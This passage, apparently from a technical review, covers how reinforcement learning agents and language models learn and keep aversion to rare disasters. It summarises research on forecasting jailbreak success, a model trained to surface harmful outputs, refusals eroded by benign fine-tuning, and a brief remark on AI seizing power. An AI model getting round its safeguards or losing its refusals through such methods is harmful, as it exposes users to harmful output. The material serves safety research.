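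Their remedy, CeSoR, makes two changes. It starts with α = 1, so that the agent learns from successes too, and lowers α to its target over the first 80% of training. It also adds a sampler that learns which conditions produce the worst returns and generates them more often, for example by making the guard appear more frequently and charge more. A fifth of the episodes keep the original conditions, and the algorithm gives less weight to episodes that the sampler has made more common. In the maze, the agent needed both changes to learn the long path. With only the gradual change in α, it learned the short path, and with only the sampler, it still failed to learn from successes.

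A perfect sampler would let an agent with α = 0.01 learn as much from 100 episodes as it otherwise would from 10,000. CeSoR's actual sampler gains less, but it helped in a driving game where the agent follows an erratic car that brakes hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR reduced losses in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the other agents. It kept a longer distance from the car and avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral agent, which maximized average reward, had. The standard CVaR agent did worse than the risk-neutral agent even on CVaR.

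CeSoR requires designers to control at least some of the training conditions, which usually means using a simulator. The sampler can identify hard braking as dangerous without being told, but only if someone has included hard braking among the things the other car can do, so CeSoR doesn't help with disasters that nobody thought to simulate.

### Learning more from ordinary trips

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, avoid blindness to success without controlling the conditions. They use the fact that CVaR at level α is the average of the value at risk (VaR) over all levels from 0 to α. On the delivery robot's short route, VaR is −1,000 at levels below 0.001 and 10 above that, so for α = 0.01 the average is −91, the same CVaR as before. Their algorithm maximizes

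(1 − ω) × CVaR + ω × average VaR

where ω is between 0 and 1. The two terms are equal, so the mixture leaves the goal unchanged, but the agent can learn them in different ways. It learns the CVaR term from the worst episodes only. For the VaR term it can learn step by step from every episode, because VaR, unlike CVaR, can be optimized through risk levels. A critic predicts many quantiles of the future return, and successful trips change these predictions as well as failed ones.

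Luo and Delage tested the method with batches of only 20 episodes. In a maze like the Guarded Maze, the short path crossed a square with a highly variable reward. With α = 0.1, the standard method could use only two episodes per batch and failed to learn a reasonable policy. The new method quickly settled on the long path. In a second task, a spacecraft received a random bonus or penalty for landing on the right half of the ground, and only the new method learned to land almost always on the left. In a pole-balancing task, the new method also combined high returns with strong risk aversion.

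These hazards are much easier to discover than a rare wreck, because the agent receives a random reward every time it enters the risky area. With batches of 20 trips, the delivery robot would see a wreck in about one batch in 50. Quantile gradients make better use of the disasters in the data but can't reveal any that are missing from it. Luo and Delage also leave open whether their VaR updates reach the best policy from any starting point. If ω shrinks to zero during training, the algorithm keeps the convergence properties of the standard method.

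An agent can also learn faster by choosing what to try. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, make an agent optimistic about actions it has seldom taken. If it has taken an action n times, their algorithm moves a share c/√n of the probability, where c is a constant, from the worst outcomes to the best possible one. The agent found policies with a high CVaR substantially faster than agents with simpler exploration strategies, including in simulated treatment of diabetes and HIV.

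The algorithm would be a poor way to learn about wrecks. With c = 1, it would ignore a 0.001 risk until the robot had taken the short route a million times and wrecked about 1,000 times. Keramati and colleagues recommend their method for outcomes that are undesirable but not catastrophic. Conservative safety critics take the opposite approach and treat unfamiliar actions as dangerous. According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods that tighten their safety limits in this way are often too conservative, and the agent still has to visit uncertain places to learn about them.

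### Extrapolating from bad outcomes to worse ones

Engineers and insurers face a similar problem when they estimate a flood or a loss larger than any on record. They use *extreme value theory*, which describes the tails of probability distributions. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold h approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*. This curve has two parameters, a scale σ and a shape ξ that determines how slowly the tail thins out. Once an algorithm has fitted the curve to moderately large losses, it can estimate the average of much larger ones:

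CVaR ≈ h + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (ρ^ξ − 1)/ξ]

Here ρ is the share of losses above h divided by α. CVaR measures losses here, so a higher value is worse. Suppose 5% of 10,000 runs lose more than h = 100, with σ = 20 and ξ = 0.2. For α = 0.001, ρ is 50 and the estimated CVaR is 273. This estimate uses 500 losses, while a direct average of the worst 0.1% would use only 10. It also depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and would be 448 if ξ were 0.4.

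*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) applied the theory to a critic. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) used it to train the policy, but had to recalculate the objective for each of the policy's parameters, so it could handle only a few. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, extended the method to neural networks by computing the effect of all the parameters at once. If the algorithm finds no threshold above which the losses fit the curve, it uses the direct average instead.

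Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested this method on a financial problem. The agent has sold an option and must pay the buyer if a share's price ends above 140. The price starts at 100 and occasionally jumps by about half. The agent trades the share over 63 days to offset the possible loss. They trained one policy with extreme value theory and another with the direct average, both at α = 0.001. On 100,000 ordinary price paths, the two policies performed almost identically. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1% of market outcomes, the average loss after hedging was 10.03 with extreme value theory and 17.49 with the direct average. The advantage persisted when they varied the number of training paths from 50,000 to 400,000.

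In a separate comparison over four training runs, however, both methods ended with similar CVaR, which they were meant to minimize. Pérez Mendoza and Godin also warn that better results on extreme paths don't imply an equal reduction in overall risk. The simulator also produced jumps during training, so the experiment tests learning from few disasters rather than from none.

Extreme value theory assumes that disasters not yet seen follow the same statistical pattern as the bad outcomes already observed. Market losses can be of any size, but the delivery robot either earns 10 or loses 1,000, so even a million safe trips include no moderately bad ones from which to extrapolate. Its designers would have to record something that varies by degree, such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian, and hope that near misses have the same causes as collisions.

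Researchers can calculate how likely a language model is to give a harmful response that it hasn't yet given. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast failures. They measure the probability of the harmful behavior for each of several hundred test prompts. They then apply a transformation suggested by extreme value theory to the ten highest values, fit a line to the results, and extend it to estimate the highest probability likely among many more prompts. A developer might use 100 failed attempts to break a model's safeguards to forecast whether any of 10,000 similar attempts would succeed.

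When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt, 72% were that close, and 34% underestimated the risk. This is accurate enough to warn a developer about a failure that no test has yet produced. The forecasts assume that the prompts people use after release resemble those in the test, so they don't cover an attacker who invents a new approach.

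A system can also learn to detect danger without any examples of disaster. *SEVI* (2026) describes FAIL-Detect, a method that learns only from a robot's successful runs and raises an alarm when a new run departs too far from them. The method depends on trouble looking unusual before it becomes irreversible. If the delivery robot's street looks the same on the day of a wreck as on any other day, the alarm will come too late or not at all.

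### Training a second model to find the failures

As a language model improves, it gives fewer bad responses, so ordinary training has fewer chances to make them less likely. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) address this in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* with RePULSe, which trains a second model to find bad responses the first might still give.

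The second model learns to produce each response y with a probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(−b × r(y))

where p(y) is the main model's probability of giving that response, r(y) is its reward and b sets how strongly the search favors low rewards. With b = 1, this increases the probability of a response with a reward of −5 by a factor of about 22,000 relative to one with a reward of 5. The factor p(y) keeps the search on mistakes that the main model might really make. The main model then trains in two ways at once. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises its average reward, and an additional term directly lowers the probability of the bad responses that the second model finds. The second model keeps training alongside the main one, so it can follow the weaknesses that remain.

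In a small test, Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2, an old and simple language model, to complete the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or parts of words). Because the completions were so short, they could calculate the exact probability that one would contain a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary training reduced that probability quickly at first, then only slightly. Training with RePULSe kept reducing it and ended with a much lower probability, and the average reward was almost the same.

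RePULSe was also used to train two chat models, with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. It achieved a better tradeoff than the other methods between average performance and the rate of very bad responses, although for the smaller model the advantage appeared only where that rate was already low. Both models also seemed more resistant to an automated attack that adds text to a prompt, but this test used only ten prompts. Each comparison gave every method the same number of sampled responses, but RePULSe needs samples from two models, so its main model received only half as many updates.

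That handicap matters when the main model still has a lot to learn. In settings where training took longer to converge, RePULSe did much worse than ordinary methods that made twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues also expect the search to be harder when the original model is already good, because the second model finds few bad responses to learn from. This could seriously limit the method for the most capable models, whose remaining failures matter most.

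RePULSe avoids real disasters because a harmful response does no damage if nobody reads it or acts on it. It also depends on a reward model that recognizes harm. If the reward model gives a dangerous response a high score, the search won't target that response, however often the main model produces it. A capable version of the second model would also be dangerous if someone stole it, because it is trained to produce harmful responses.

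### Learning from someone else's disasters

People usually learn that traffic is dangerous from their parents' warnings or from seeing what happens to others, and rarely by being hit by a car. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, try to give an agent similar secondhand fear. They store short examples of danger in its memory and penalize it when its behavior resembles those examples.

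Sanchez and colleagues collected 38 dangerous sequences, each showing three steps toward a fatal outcome, and 38 harmless ones. They used sequences instead of single images because danger often depends on what the agent is doing. A driver has to go near other cars without hitting them, and a single image of a nearby car doesn't show whether the driver is about to hit it. They trained a neural network with an external memory to tell the dangerous and harmless sequences apart. As the agent moves, the network compares the agent's last three images with the stored examples. If the estimated probability of danger exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a penalty.

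They tested this in Sidewalk, a simulated environment in which the agent sees through a camera and must walk along a sidewalk to a goal. Stepping into the street ends the episode without any penalty, so the reward alone does not indicate danger. An episode lasts at most 150 steps. The table shows averages over five training runs of 1,000 episodes each.

| Fear signal | Average episode length | Average task reward | Highest task reward |
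|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 0 | none |
| Single images | 61 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

The low and middle thresholds lengthened the average episode by 12% and 18%, which suggests that the agent learned some avoidance. But it hardly ever reached the goal at any threshold, so surviving longer achieved little. By comparison, an earlier method that started from a known good policy earned 0.769. Sanchez and colleagues attribute the agent's low rewards partly to their learning algorithm, which explores poorly.

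At the threshold of 0.25, even a weak resemblance to the examples brought a penalty, and the agent avoided the feared area entirely. Sanchez and colleagues compare this to generalized anxiety disorder, in which, according to one theory, people associate danger with irrelevant features of a situation and feel constantly at risk. At 0.95, the agent took more risks and had shorter episodes than without any fear. With single images, it received a small penalty almost constantly, so ending the episode early became the better option. Intrinsic fear has the same weakness when the penalty for escaping exceeds the penalty for crashing.

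The agent in this experiment got its examples without dying, but someone had to steer it toward the street to record them. That is easy in a simulator. For a real robot, the examples would have to come from accident records or staged accidents, and the robot would have to recognize when its own situation resembled them.

### What each approach needs in place of disasters

With intrinsic fear, one crash supplies several danger states, but they all come from the same accident, so the agent learns little from them about other kinds of accident. The original method also requires the agent to have catastrophes of its own before it can learn what is dangerous. Supplying examples in advance removes that requirement, though the Sidewalk results are weak evidence that this works.

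The evidence for safety critics is better. Recovery RL performed well after training on practice data with only about 18 violations, provided the designers could stage them where failure did little harm. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) takes a similar approach on real robots, using a learned model of the environment and a recovery policy to reduce failures that need human help. A critic can learn from a few disasters if they resemble the ones the agent will face. Without such preparation, a cost limit has no effect until the first accident.

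CVaR needs the most data. The remedies for this work when designers can make hard conditions more common, or when bad outcomes come in degrees. They help little with a crash on a real street that either happens or doesn't.

An AI can be trained to be risk-averse over resources without any disasters, because the trainer can calculate the right answer to any gamble from the utility function. The uncertainty is whether what the AI learns from small gambles carries over to a real opportunity to seize power.

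Blocking is the most plausible way to learn without harm, because a human supervisor can stop a catastrophe while still recording the attempt, and a shield computed from a correct model needs no examples. A blocker that relies on a learned recovery policy gives only partial protection. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), recovery interventions reduced falls during training by a factor of 21 for one simulated robot but only by a factor of 2 to 3 for two others, counting the falls needed to train the recovery policy. For another robot, poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as an ordinary algorithm without one. *SafeExplorer* recommends learning from recorded data, without letting the agent experiment, when even one fall during training would be too many.

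## Whether learned aversion lasts

An agent that avoids a danger stops collecting evidence about it. Once the delivery robot always takes the long route, it records no more wrecks on the short one. This would be harmless if the robot kept its estimates in a table, where each entry stays the same until the robot returns to that state. But a neural network doesn't store a separate entry for each state, and as Lipton and colleagues point out, nothing prevents its policy from drifting back toward catastrophes it has forgotten.

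### How success erases the lesson

Suppose a replay buffer holds one million steps, 5 of which are danger states, and the agent trains on random batches of 32. The average batch then contains 32 × 5 / 1,000,000 = 0.00016 danger states, so one appears about once in 6,250 updates. Between appearances, the network trains on about 200,000 examples in which nothing goes wrong.

A larger buffer only postpones the loss. If the agent trains on one batch of 32 after every step, it draws each stored step 32 times on average before newer steps replace it, whatever the size of the buffer. It therefore draws the 5 danger states about 160 times in total before they are gone. Keeping every step forever doesn't help much, because danger states become an ever smaller share of the data. Between the agent's millionth and ten-millionth steps, it would draw the 5 states about 370 times, or once in 24,000 updates.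 Over the next 90 million steps, it would draw them only about 370 more times.

Suppose a car earns more the faster it drives but crashes at 100 kilometers per hour. While its buffer contains crashes, the network gives 100 a very low value, and the car keeps to speeds between 60 and 80. It earns 6 points at 60, 7 at 70 and 8 at 80. After the crashes have left the buffer, the network trains only on these speeds. Because the same weights produce its estimate for 100, training can also change that estimate, and there are no longer any crashes in the data to keep it low. If the network extrapolated linearly, it would value 100 at 10 points, so the car would speed up and crash.

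Q-learning can speed up this drift. Its target for each state includes the highest estimated value among the actions available next. If the estimate for one untried action is too high, the error also raises the estimated value of the states from which the agent could take that action, and the agent moves closer to the danger. A new crash then adds examples of failure to the buffer, the estimate falls, and the cycle starts again. This would explain why the plain deep Q-network (DQN) ended up failing at a constant rate in Cart-Pole.

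A cost critic that learns from the same kind of buffer can forget in the same way. Constrained training also lowers the multiplier ν while the agent stays under its limit, so the penalty for harm may be low just when the critic has become unreliable. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does not prevent this forgetting either, because the worst 1% of a careful agent's episodes contain no disasters to learn from.

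### Protecting the memory

The intrinsic fear method never discards examples from its danger buffer and draws half of every batch from it, so the same 5 danger states would fill 16 of the 32 places. The fear model would train on each state about three times per update, compared with about once in 31,000 updates if the examples came from the ordinary buffer. Sampling them this often would keep the model from forgetting them, but it may memorize the 5 images and fail to recognize the same hazard from another angle.

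The danger buffer also keeps records of dangers that no longer exist. Suppose a worker repairs a weak floor without changing how it looks. If every record in the danger buffer shows that floor, and a tenth of the records in the safe buffer now show it too, a perfectly trained fear model still gives it a score of 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91. The robot would have to cross the floor very often before the score fell much, and the penalty discourages it from crossing at all. When the outcome could be catastrophic, avoiding a safe floor is probably a better mistake than crossing a dangerous one.

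Designers can instead freeze the danger model, like the frozen blocker discussed earlier, but it then won't learn about new dangers. The policy still drifts, so the frozen model has to stay on. Freezing the policy too would end the drift, but it would also stop the agent from adapting to anything else.

Another remedy lets the network keep learning while protecting the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The best-known version, *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), minimizes

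loss on new data + (κ/2) Σ Iᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight of the network, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the earlier task, Iᵢ is its estimated importance for that task, and κ sets how strongly the weights are protected. With κ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if the weight's importance is 100, but only 0.005 if its importance is 1. The network therefore learns the new task mostly by changing weights that the old task hardly used.

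EWC may fail to preserve an agent's aversion to rare disasters. It estimates each weight's importance from data usually taken from the end of the earlier task. By then a successful agent no longer visits danger states, so EWC may rate the weights that keep the agent away from them as unimportant. Designers could avoid this by including stored danger states in the estimate, but that again requires a permanent danger buffer.

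None of these remedies protects against a danger whose appearance has changed. If a robot has learned to fear a wooden staircase and the owner then carpets the stairs, the danger buffer still contains pictures of wood, the frozen model still detects wood, and EWC still preserves the weights that recognized wood. The robot needs new examples, but its caution keeps it from collecting them, so someone has to supply them, for example by simulating falls on carpeted stairs or by bringing back a human supervisor for a while.

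### Violations after a change of task

Researchers can measure forgetting directly by changing the task during training. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) compares Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits safety violations but not forgetting, with PPO+EWC, a standard policy gradient algorithm combined with EWC. CPO forgot more and had lower *backward transfer*, which measures how training on later tasks affects performance on earlier ones. Safe EWC, a modified algorithm that takes safety into account, still reduced forgetting.

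*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) measures safety violations as tasks change. In one test, a simulated robot arm first learns to operate a faucet and then has to press a button, while the definition of a safety violation stays the same. Under CPO, violations spiked when the task changed. They spiked again when the arm returned to the button task after working on others. Safe EWC stayed within its safety constraints through these changes.

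The first spike isn't clear evidence of forgetting, because the arm had never pressed a button and had to learn how its new movements could cause violations. The second spike is stronger evidence. CPO learns only from fresh runs of its current policy, so whatever it had learned about pressing buttons safely could survive only in its weights, and too little did. An agent with CPO may therefore have to relearn the same lesson through new violations each time its work changes.

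Safe EWC probably gave up some reward for its better safety record. CPO was earning more reward when its violations spiked, and the 2026 paper concludes that Safe EWC likely puts safety ahead of performance. A robot arm that does less also hits fewer things, so part of the improvement may come from the arm doing less.

Both methods also had help that a working robot might not get. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* assumes that the algorithm knows when the task changes and that the safety constraint is the same in every task. A delivery robot gets no signal when wet leaves first make a familiar street slippery. The paper's constraints are also soft, so the agent should keep violations few but may commit some. Such an agent keeps producing examples of harm, and a good method only has to make it relearn quickly, which isn't enough if a single violation is catastrophic.

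### Animals that go on avoiding

Animals often have the opposite problem from the DQN and keep avoiding a threat after it has gone. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidance learning*, trace the attempts to explain this back to the psychologist Orval Mowrer's *two-factor theory*. If a shock repeatedly follows a tone, the animal comes to fear the tone. It then learns to jump away, because jumping ends the tone and the relief from fear reinforces the jump. Mowrer regarded avoiding the shock as a by-product. This suited psychologists of the time, who couldn't accept a shock that never happened as the cause of a behavior.

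Every successful jump exposes the animal to the tone without the shock, and repeated exposure of this kind normally weakens fear, a process psychologists call *extinction*. According to two-factor theory, the relief should fade with the fear, and the animal should stop jumping. If the shock still follows the tone, the animal should then get hurt and have to learn again. The theory thus predicts for animals roughly the cycle that Lipton and colleagues found in the DQN.

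Dogs did not behave this way in an experiment that Solomon, Kamin and Wynne published in 1953. They learned to jump over a barrier when they heard a buzzer that had previously come before a shock. The experimenters then switched off the shock for good and sounded the buzzer repeatedly to extinguish the fear, but the dogs kept jumping long afterward. Defenders of the theory, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, reply that fear is best understood as an internal state or expectation, so an animal may be afraid without showing it. That makes the theory harder to refute, but it doesn't explain why the expectation survives so many harmless trials.

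*A temporal difference account of avoidance learning* (Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues, 2008) models avoidance with the kind of learning rule that Q-learning uses, which moves each state's estimate toward the estimate for the next state. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) explains the model with the example of a rat in a box. A light comes on, and if the rat stays where it is, it passes through states 1 to 6 and receives a shock in state 6. At any time, it can jump over a barrier to safety with a small effort.

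At first the rat stays put, and the shock gives state 6 a bad value. Over repeated trials this bad value spreads backward to state 5, then state 4, and finally to state 1, where the light comes on. The rat then learns to jump at once. State 1 becomes less unpleasant because it leads to safety, which is why a well-trained animal can avoid a shock without seeming afraid. But the rat now rarely enters states 2 to 6, so they keep their bad values even if the experimenter switches off the shock.

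The model also predicts that avoidance will eventually fade. Occasionally the rat jumps a little late, passes through state 2 unharmed, and learns that this state is less bad than it seemed. Suppose that each late jump closes a tenth of the gap between how bad state 2 seems and how bad it is. Seven late jumps would then close about half the gap. If the rat is late on one trial in 20, this would take about 140 trials, and by then the rat's estimate of state 3 will have hardly begun to improve.

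Rodents followed this pattern in an experiment that Moutoussis and colleagues use to illustrate the model. The animals first received shocks about 10 seconds after the light, with no way to escape. The experimenters then opened the way to safety and switched off the shocks at the same moment. Over the next 20 trials, the animals still learned to jump faster. They kept this up for many more trials, but after 270 they were staying past the time when the shock used to come.

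The simulated rat unlearned its avoidance much sooner when it couldn't jump and had to sit through all six states without a shock. Therapists use the same principle in *exposure with response prevention*, in which patients enter a situation they fear and don't do what they normally do to protect themselves. In the simulation, forced exposure only had to reduce the bad values until the rat would stay long enough to learn the rest on its own.

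How long avoidance lasts depends on the animal and its training. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats practiced avoiding a shock for either 8 or 20 days. After four days of response prevention, the 20-day rats remained more fearful than the 8-day rats and kept avoiding the shock. But *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* reports three experiments in which rats that had been able to avoid shocks lost their fear about as readily as the comparison rats. Long practice at avoiding a threat may therefore make fear harder to unlearn, but avoidance doesn't always have that effect.

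According to *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning*, one strain of anxious rats keeps avoiding a shock that has been turned off, partly because the rats avoid so consistently that they can't discover it has gone. Even after they had begun to avoid less by the end of a session, they avoided again on the first trial of the next one. The shock-free trials seem to have suppressed the learned aversion without erasing it.

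### What the rats suggest about machines

The comparison shows that successful avoidance doesn't by itself destroy an aversion. In Moutoussis and colleagues' model, each state has its own value, so a state that the rat never enters keeps its value indefinitely. The DQN loses its aversion because its states share weights. A machine with a separate, permanent record of danger should behave more like the rat, but it should also have trouble detecting that a danger has gone, as the rat does with the repaired floor.

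But the animal experiments aren't evidence that calling a signal "fear" makes it durable. They also measured the persistence of avoidance after the threat had gone, when it was wasted effort, whereas designers want avoidance to persist while the threat remains. And 270 trials is a short time for a machine, since a delivery robot could get through them in weeks. The model may not fit people well either. Under the model, avoidance fades by itself, but Moutoussis and colleagues note that this doesn't seem to happen in psychiatric disorders.

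Their 2018 article also makes a point about evidence that applies directly to rare disasters. If an agent enters a situation that it thinks may be dangerous and nothing bad happens, it should become more confident that the situation is safe, as long as it gave that possibility some weight beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that it is safe is

p / [p + q(1 − p)]

where p is the previous probability and q is the chance of coming through unharmed if the danger is real. For a rare danger, q is so close to 1 that the answer barely changes. Suppose the robot's owner thinks there is an even chance that the short route, with its 0.001 risk of a wreck, has become perfectly safe. After 162 safe trips, the owner should still put the chance that it is dangerous at 46%. In the table-based example at the start, 162 safe trips removed four fifths of a wreck's effect on the robot's estimate.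 Ordinary Q-learning thus discards the lesson of a rare disaster long before there is much evidence that the danger has passed.

People's fears can grow without any harm. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that an anxious person may treat a harmless visit to a coffee shop as a narrow escape, and so count it as evidence of danger. Intrinsic fear does the reverse. It puts a state that the agent survives into the safe buffer, however close the agent came to disaster. Labeling near misses as dangerous would give designers new examples of danger without any catastrophes. It could also make the agent more fearful with every safe trip, so designers would need to define a near miss by a physical measurement, such as distance, rather than by the fear score.

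### Language models that stop refusing

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. They or their customers then often *fine-tune* the models, which means training them further for a particular job. The new examples usually include no refusals, so the model is in much the same position as an agent whose buffer contains no crashes.

*Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* (Qi et al., 2023) drew attention to the problem. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites it among several studies that found even harmless samples from standard training sets can compromise a model's safety.

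Newer models still have this weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, then tested them on harmful requests. Both models became substantially less safe, though safety fell less than it did after training on openly harmful examples. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Freezing the weights in which a model learned to refuse is therefore not enough to preserve its refusals, because the added weights can still change the model's output.

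*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* lists findings that could explain why learned aversion fades: safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response, it depends on a small share of the weights, and models tend to revert to what they learned from the far larger body of text they trained on earlier. The choice of harmless examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies an apparent improvement, in which a model learns to answer harmless requests it used to refuse, and examines when this also makes it more willing to answer harmful ones. Developers correcting an overcautious model have to watch for that side effect.

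Fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals may leave much of its safety training intact. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that in models that respond to sound, harmless fine-tuning suppressed refusals but not the ability to detect harmful requests. By contrast, the dogs studied in 1953 kept avoiding even after treatment meant to remove their fear. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns safety training into a refusal, and that this explains why refusals are fragile and why developers can restore them. If that is right, repairing a model should take much less work than training it to refuse in the first place.

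The proposed protections resemble those for agents. *RefusalGuard* is designed to preserve the internal patterns that refusals depend on while the model learns its new task, much as EWC protects important weights. On the school mathematics problems, it kept the models much safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, with competitive accuracy. This is good evidence that it protects against accidental damage, but the test covered only two fairly small models and one harmless task, so it's unclear how well it would work for the largest systems or after many rounds of training. Like EWC, it only preserves what the model has already learned, so it can't add a refusal for a kind of harm that the developers never covered.

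Developers could also mix refusals into the new training data, much as a permanent danger buffer keeps old crashes in training, or put a separate guard model in front of the system, which later fine-tuning wouldn't change. All of these measures work only if whoever fine-tunes the model chooses to use them, and someone who downloads its weights can leave them out. Later fine-tuning could also weaken risk aversion over resources, since developers would train it into the model and then keep training the model for other work. They would have to retest it after every round, as they would a model's refusals.

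## Whether the aversion attaches to the right things

A lasting aversion can still be misplaced. The agent may underestimate a real danger, avoid so much that it becomes useless, or fear something that merely accompanies the danger. Correcting one of these errors can make another worse. For example, the simplest way to correct too little fear is to make the agent more fearful of everything, which may lead it to avoid too much.

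### Why cost critics underestimate danger

Cost critics tend to underestimate future cost because the agent picks the actions with the lowest estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 8 three quarters of the time, so it averages 9, which is below the true cost. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate averages almost exactly 8.

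Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, state the general rule for noise that averages zero:

E[ min (Q_C(s′, a′) + noise) ] ≤ min Q_C(s′, a′)

Let a* be the action with the lowest true cost. The lowest noisy estimate is never higher than the noisy estimate for a*, which on average equals the true minimum. The lowest noisy estimate therefore averages no more than the true minimum, and usually less.

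If the critic learns from the lowest estimate, the error also spreads to earlier steps. With γ = 0.99, underestimating the next cost by 1 at every step could add up to an error of 99. The cost critics described earlier learn from the policy's own next action instead of the one with the lowest estimated cost, but the policy reintroduces the bias. When the agent exceeds its cost limit, training shifts the policy toward actions with low estimated costs, including many whose costs the critic has underestimated.

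Gao and colleagues measured the bias of the cost critics in Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and a multiplier method by comparing their estimates with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. Both critics underestimated cost consistently and significantly across several environments. Ordinary critics, by contrast, overestimate reward. The agent can correct either error by trying the action, but if it has underestimated the cost, trying the action does harm.

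### A memory of unsafe states

Their remedy, MICE, raises the estimated cost of states that resemble places where the agent has already incurred a cost. It stores such states in a memory named after *flashbulb memory*, people's vivid recall of shocking events. To make comparison cheap, it compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers that roughly preserves distances. It then finds the 10 stored states nearest to the current one and calculates an *intrinsic cost*:

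intrinsic cost = √ Σ [ 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001) ]

If the current state matches all 10 stored states, the intrinsic cost is 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 from each it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. After rescaling, the algorithm adds it to the critic's target:

c + β × intrinsic cost + γ Q_C(s′, a′)

The correction raises the weight β when the critic has recently underestimated the costs the agent then incurred, and lowers it when the critic has overestimated them. Conservative safety critics are also designed to overestimate danger, but they do so for unfamiliar actions, whereas MICE does so near harm recorded in its memory.

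Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks, with six runs per method and a cost limit of 25. In four tasks, a point or a car had to reach goals among hazards or circle without crossing a boundary. In the other four, robots had to run under a speed limit. MICE broke the limits much less than the other methods and earned similar or higher rewards. In the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. It was as safe there as Sauté and Simmer, two methods designed to avoid all violations, and earned more reward. Its cost estimates were also close to the true values.

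Replacing the intrinsic cost in MICE with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 reduced reward in every case, and the agent broke the limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. A constant raises the cost estimates for all actions equally, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer a safe action to a dangerous one. The benefit of MICE therefore seems to come from where it adds the cost rather than from greater caution overall.

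MICE is less suited to rare catastrophes. Its memory holds unsafe states from the policy's previous round of training, so an agent that stayed safe for long would have few left to compare new states with. β also shrinks toward zero as training continues, which helps the estimates converge to the true costs. The convergence proof assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the disastrous ones. In the tests, costs were frequent enough for a limit of 25 per episode to make sense. For driving, where unsafe experience is too expensive to collect, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from recorded data.

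### Learned costs that miss the worst cases

A simulator can report the true cost of every step, but many harms can't be measured this way, so designers have to infer their cost from human judgments. The standard method, the *Bradley–Terry model*, gives each run a cost score. It assumes that the further apart two scores are, the more likely people are to prefer the run with the lower score. Safe RLHF trains its cost model this way and adds safety labels.

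Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that such a model can rank every run correctly and still get the average badly wrong. Suppose the limit on average cost is 20, nine runs have a cost of 10 each, and a tenth has a cost of 210. The average is 30, which is over the limit. A learned model that places the limit at zero might score the nine safe runs at −1 and the unsafe one at +3. Every label and comparison is right, but the average score is −0.6, so the agent appears to be within its limit.

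The error matters because penalties in robotics are often *heavy-tailed*, with a few runs far worse than the rest. A robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to be in a bad position and hit another. The Bradley–Terry model tends to produce a more symmetric spread of scores, which understates how bad the worst runs are.

Li and colleagues therefore train the model to score unsafe runs above a margin, not just above zero. If the margin raised the unsafe run's score in the example from 3 to 12, the average would become 0.3 and the agent would be over its limit. During training, the algorithm adjusts the margin until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share that people label unsafe.

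They compared the methods on three navigation tasks, with five runs each. The table gives the true average cost, followed by the reward.

| Source of the cost signal | Goal (limit 20) | Push (limit 35) | Button (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 20.7 / 23.5 | 36.2 / 4.8 | 38.3 / 9.0 |
| Standard preference model | 27.0 / 24.3 | 41.9 / 4.1 | 50.8 / 9.0 |
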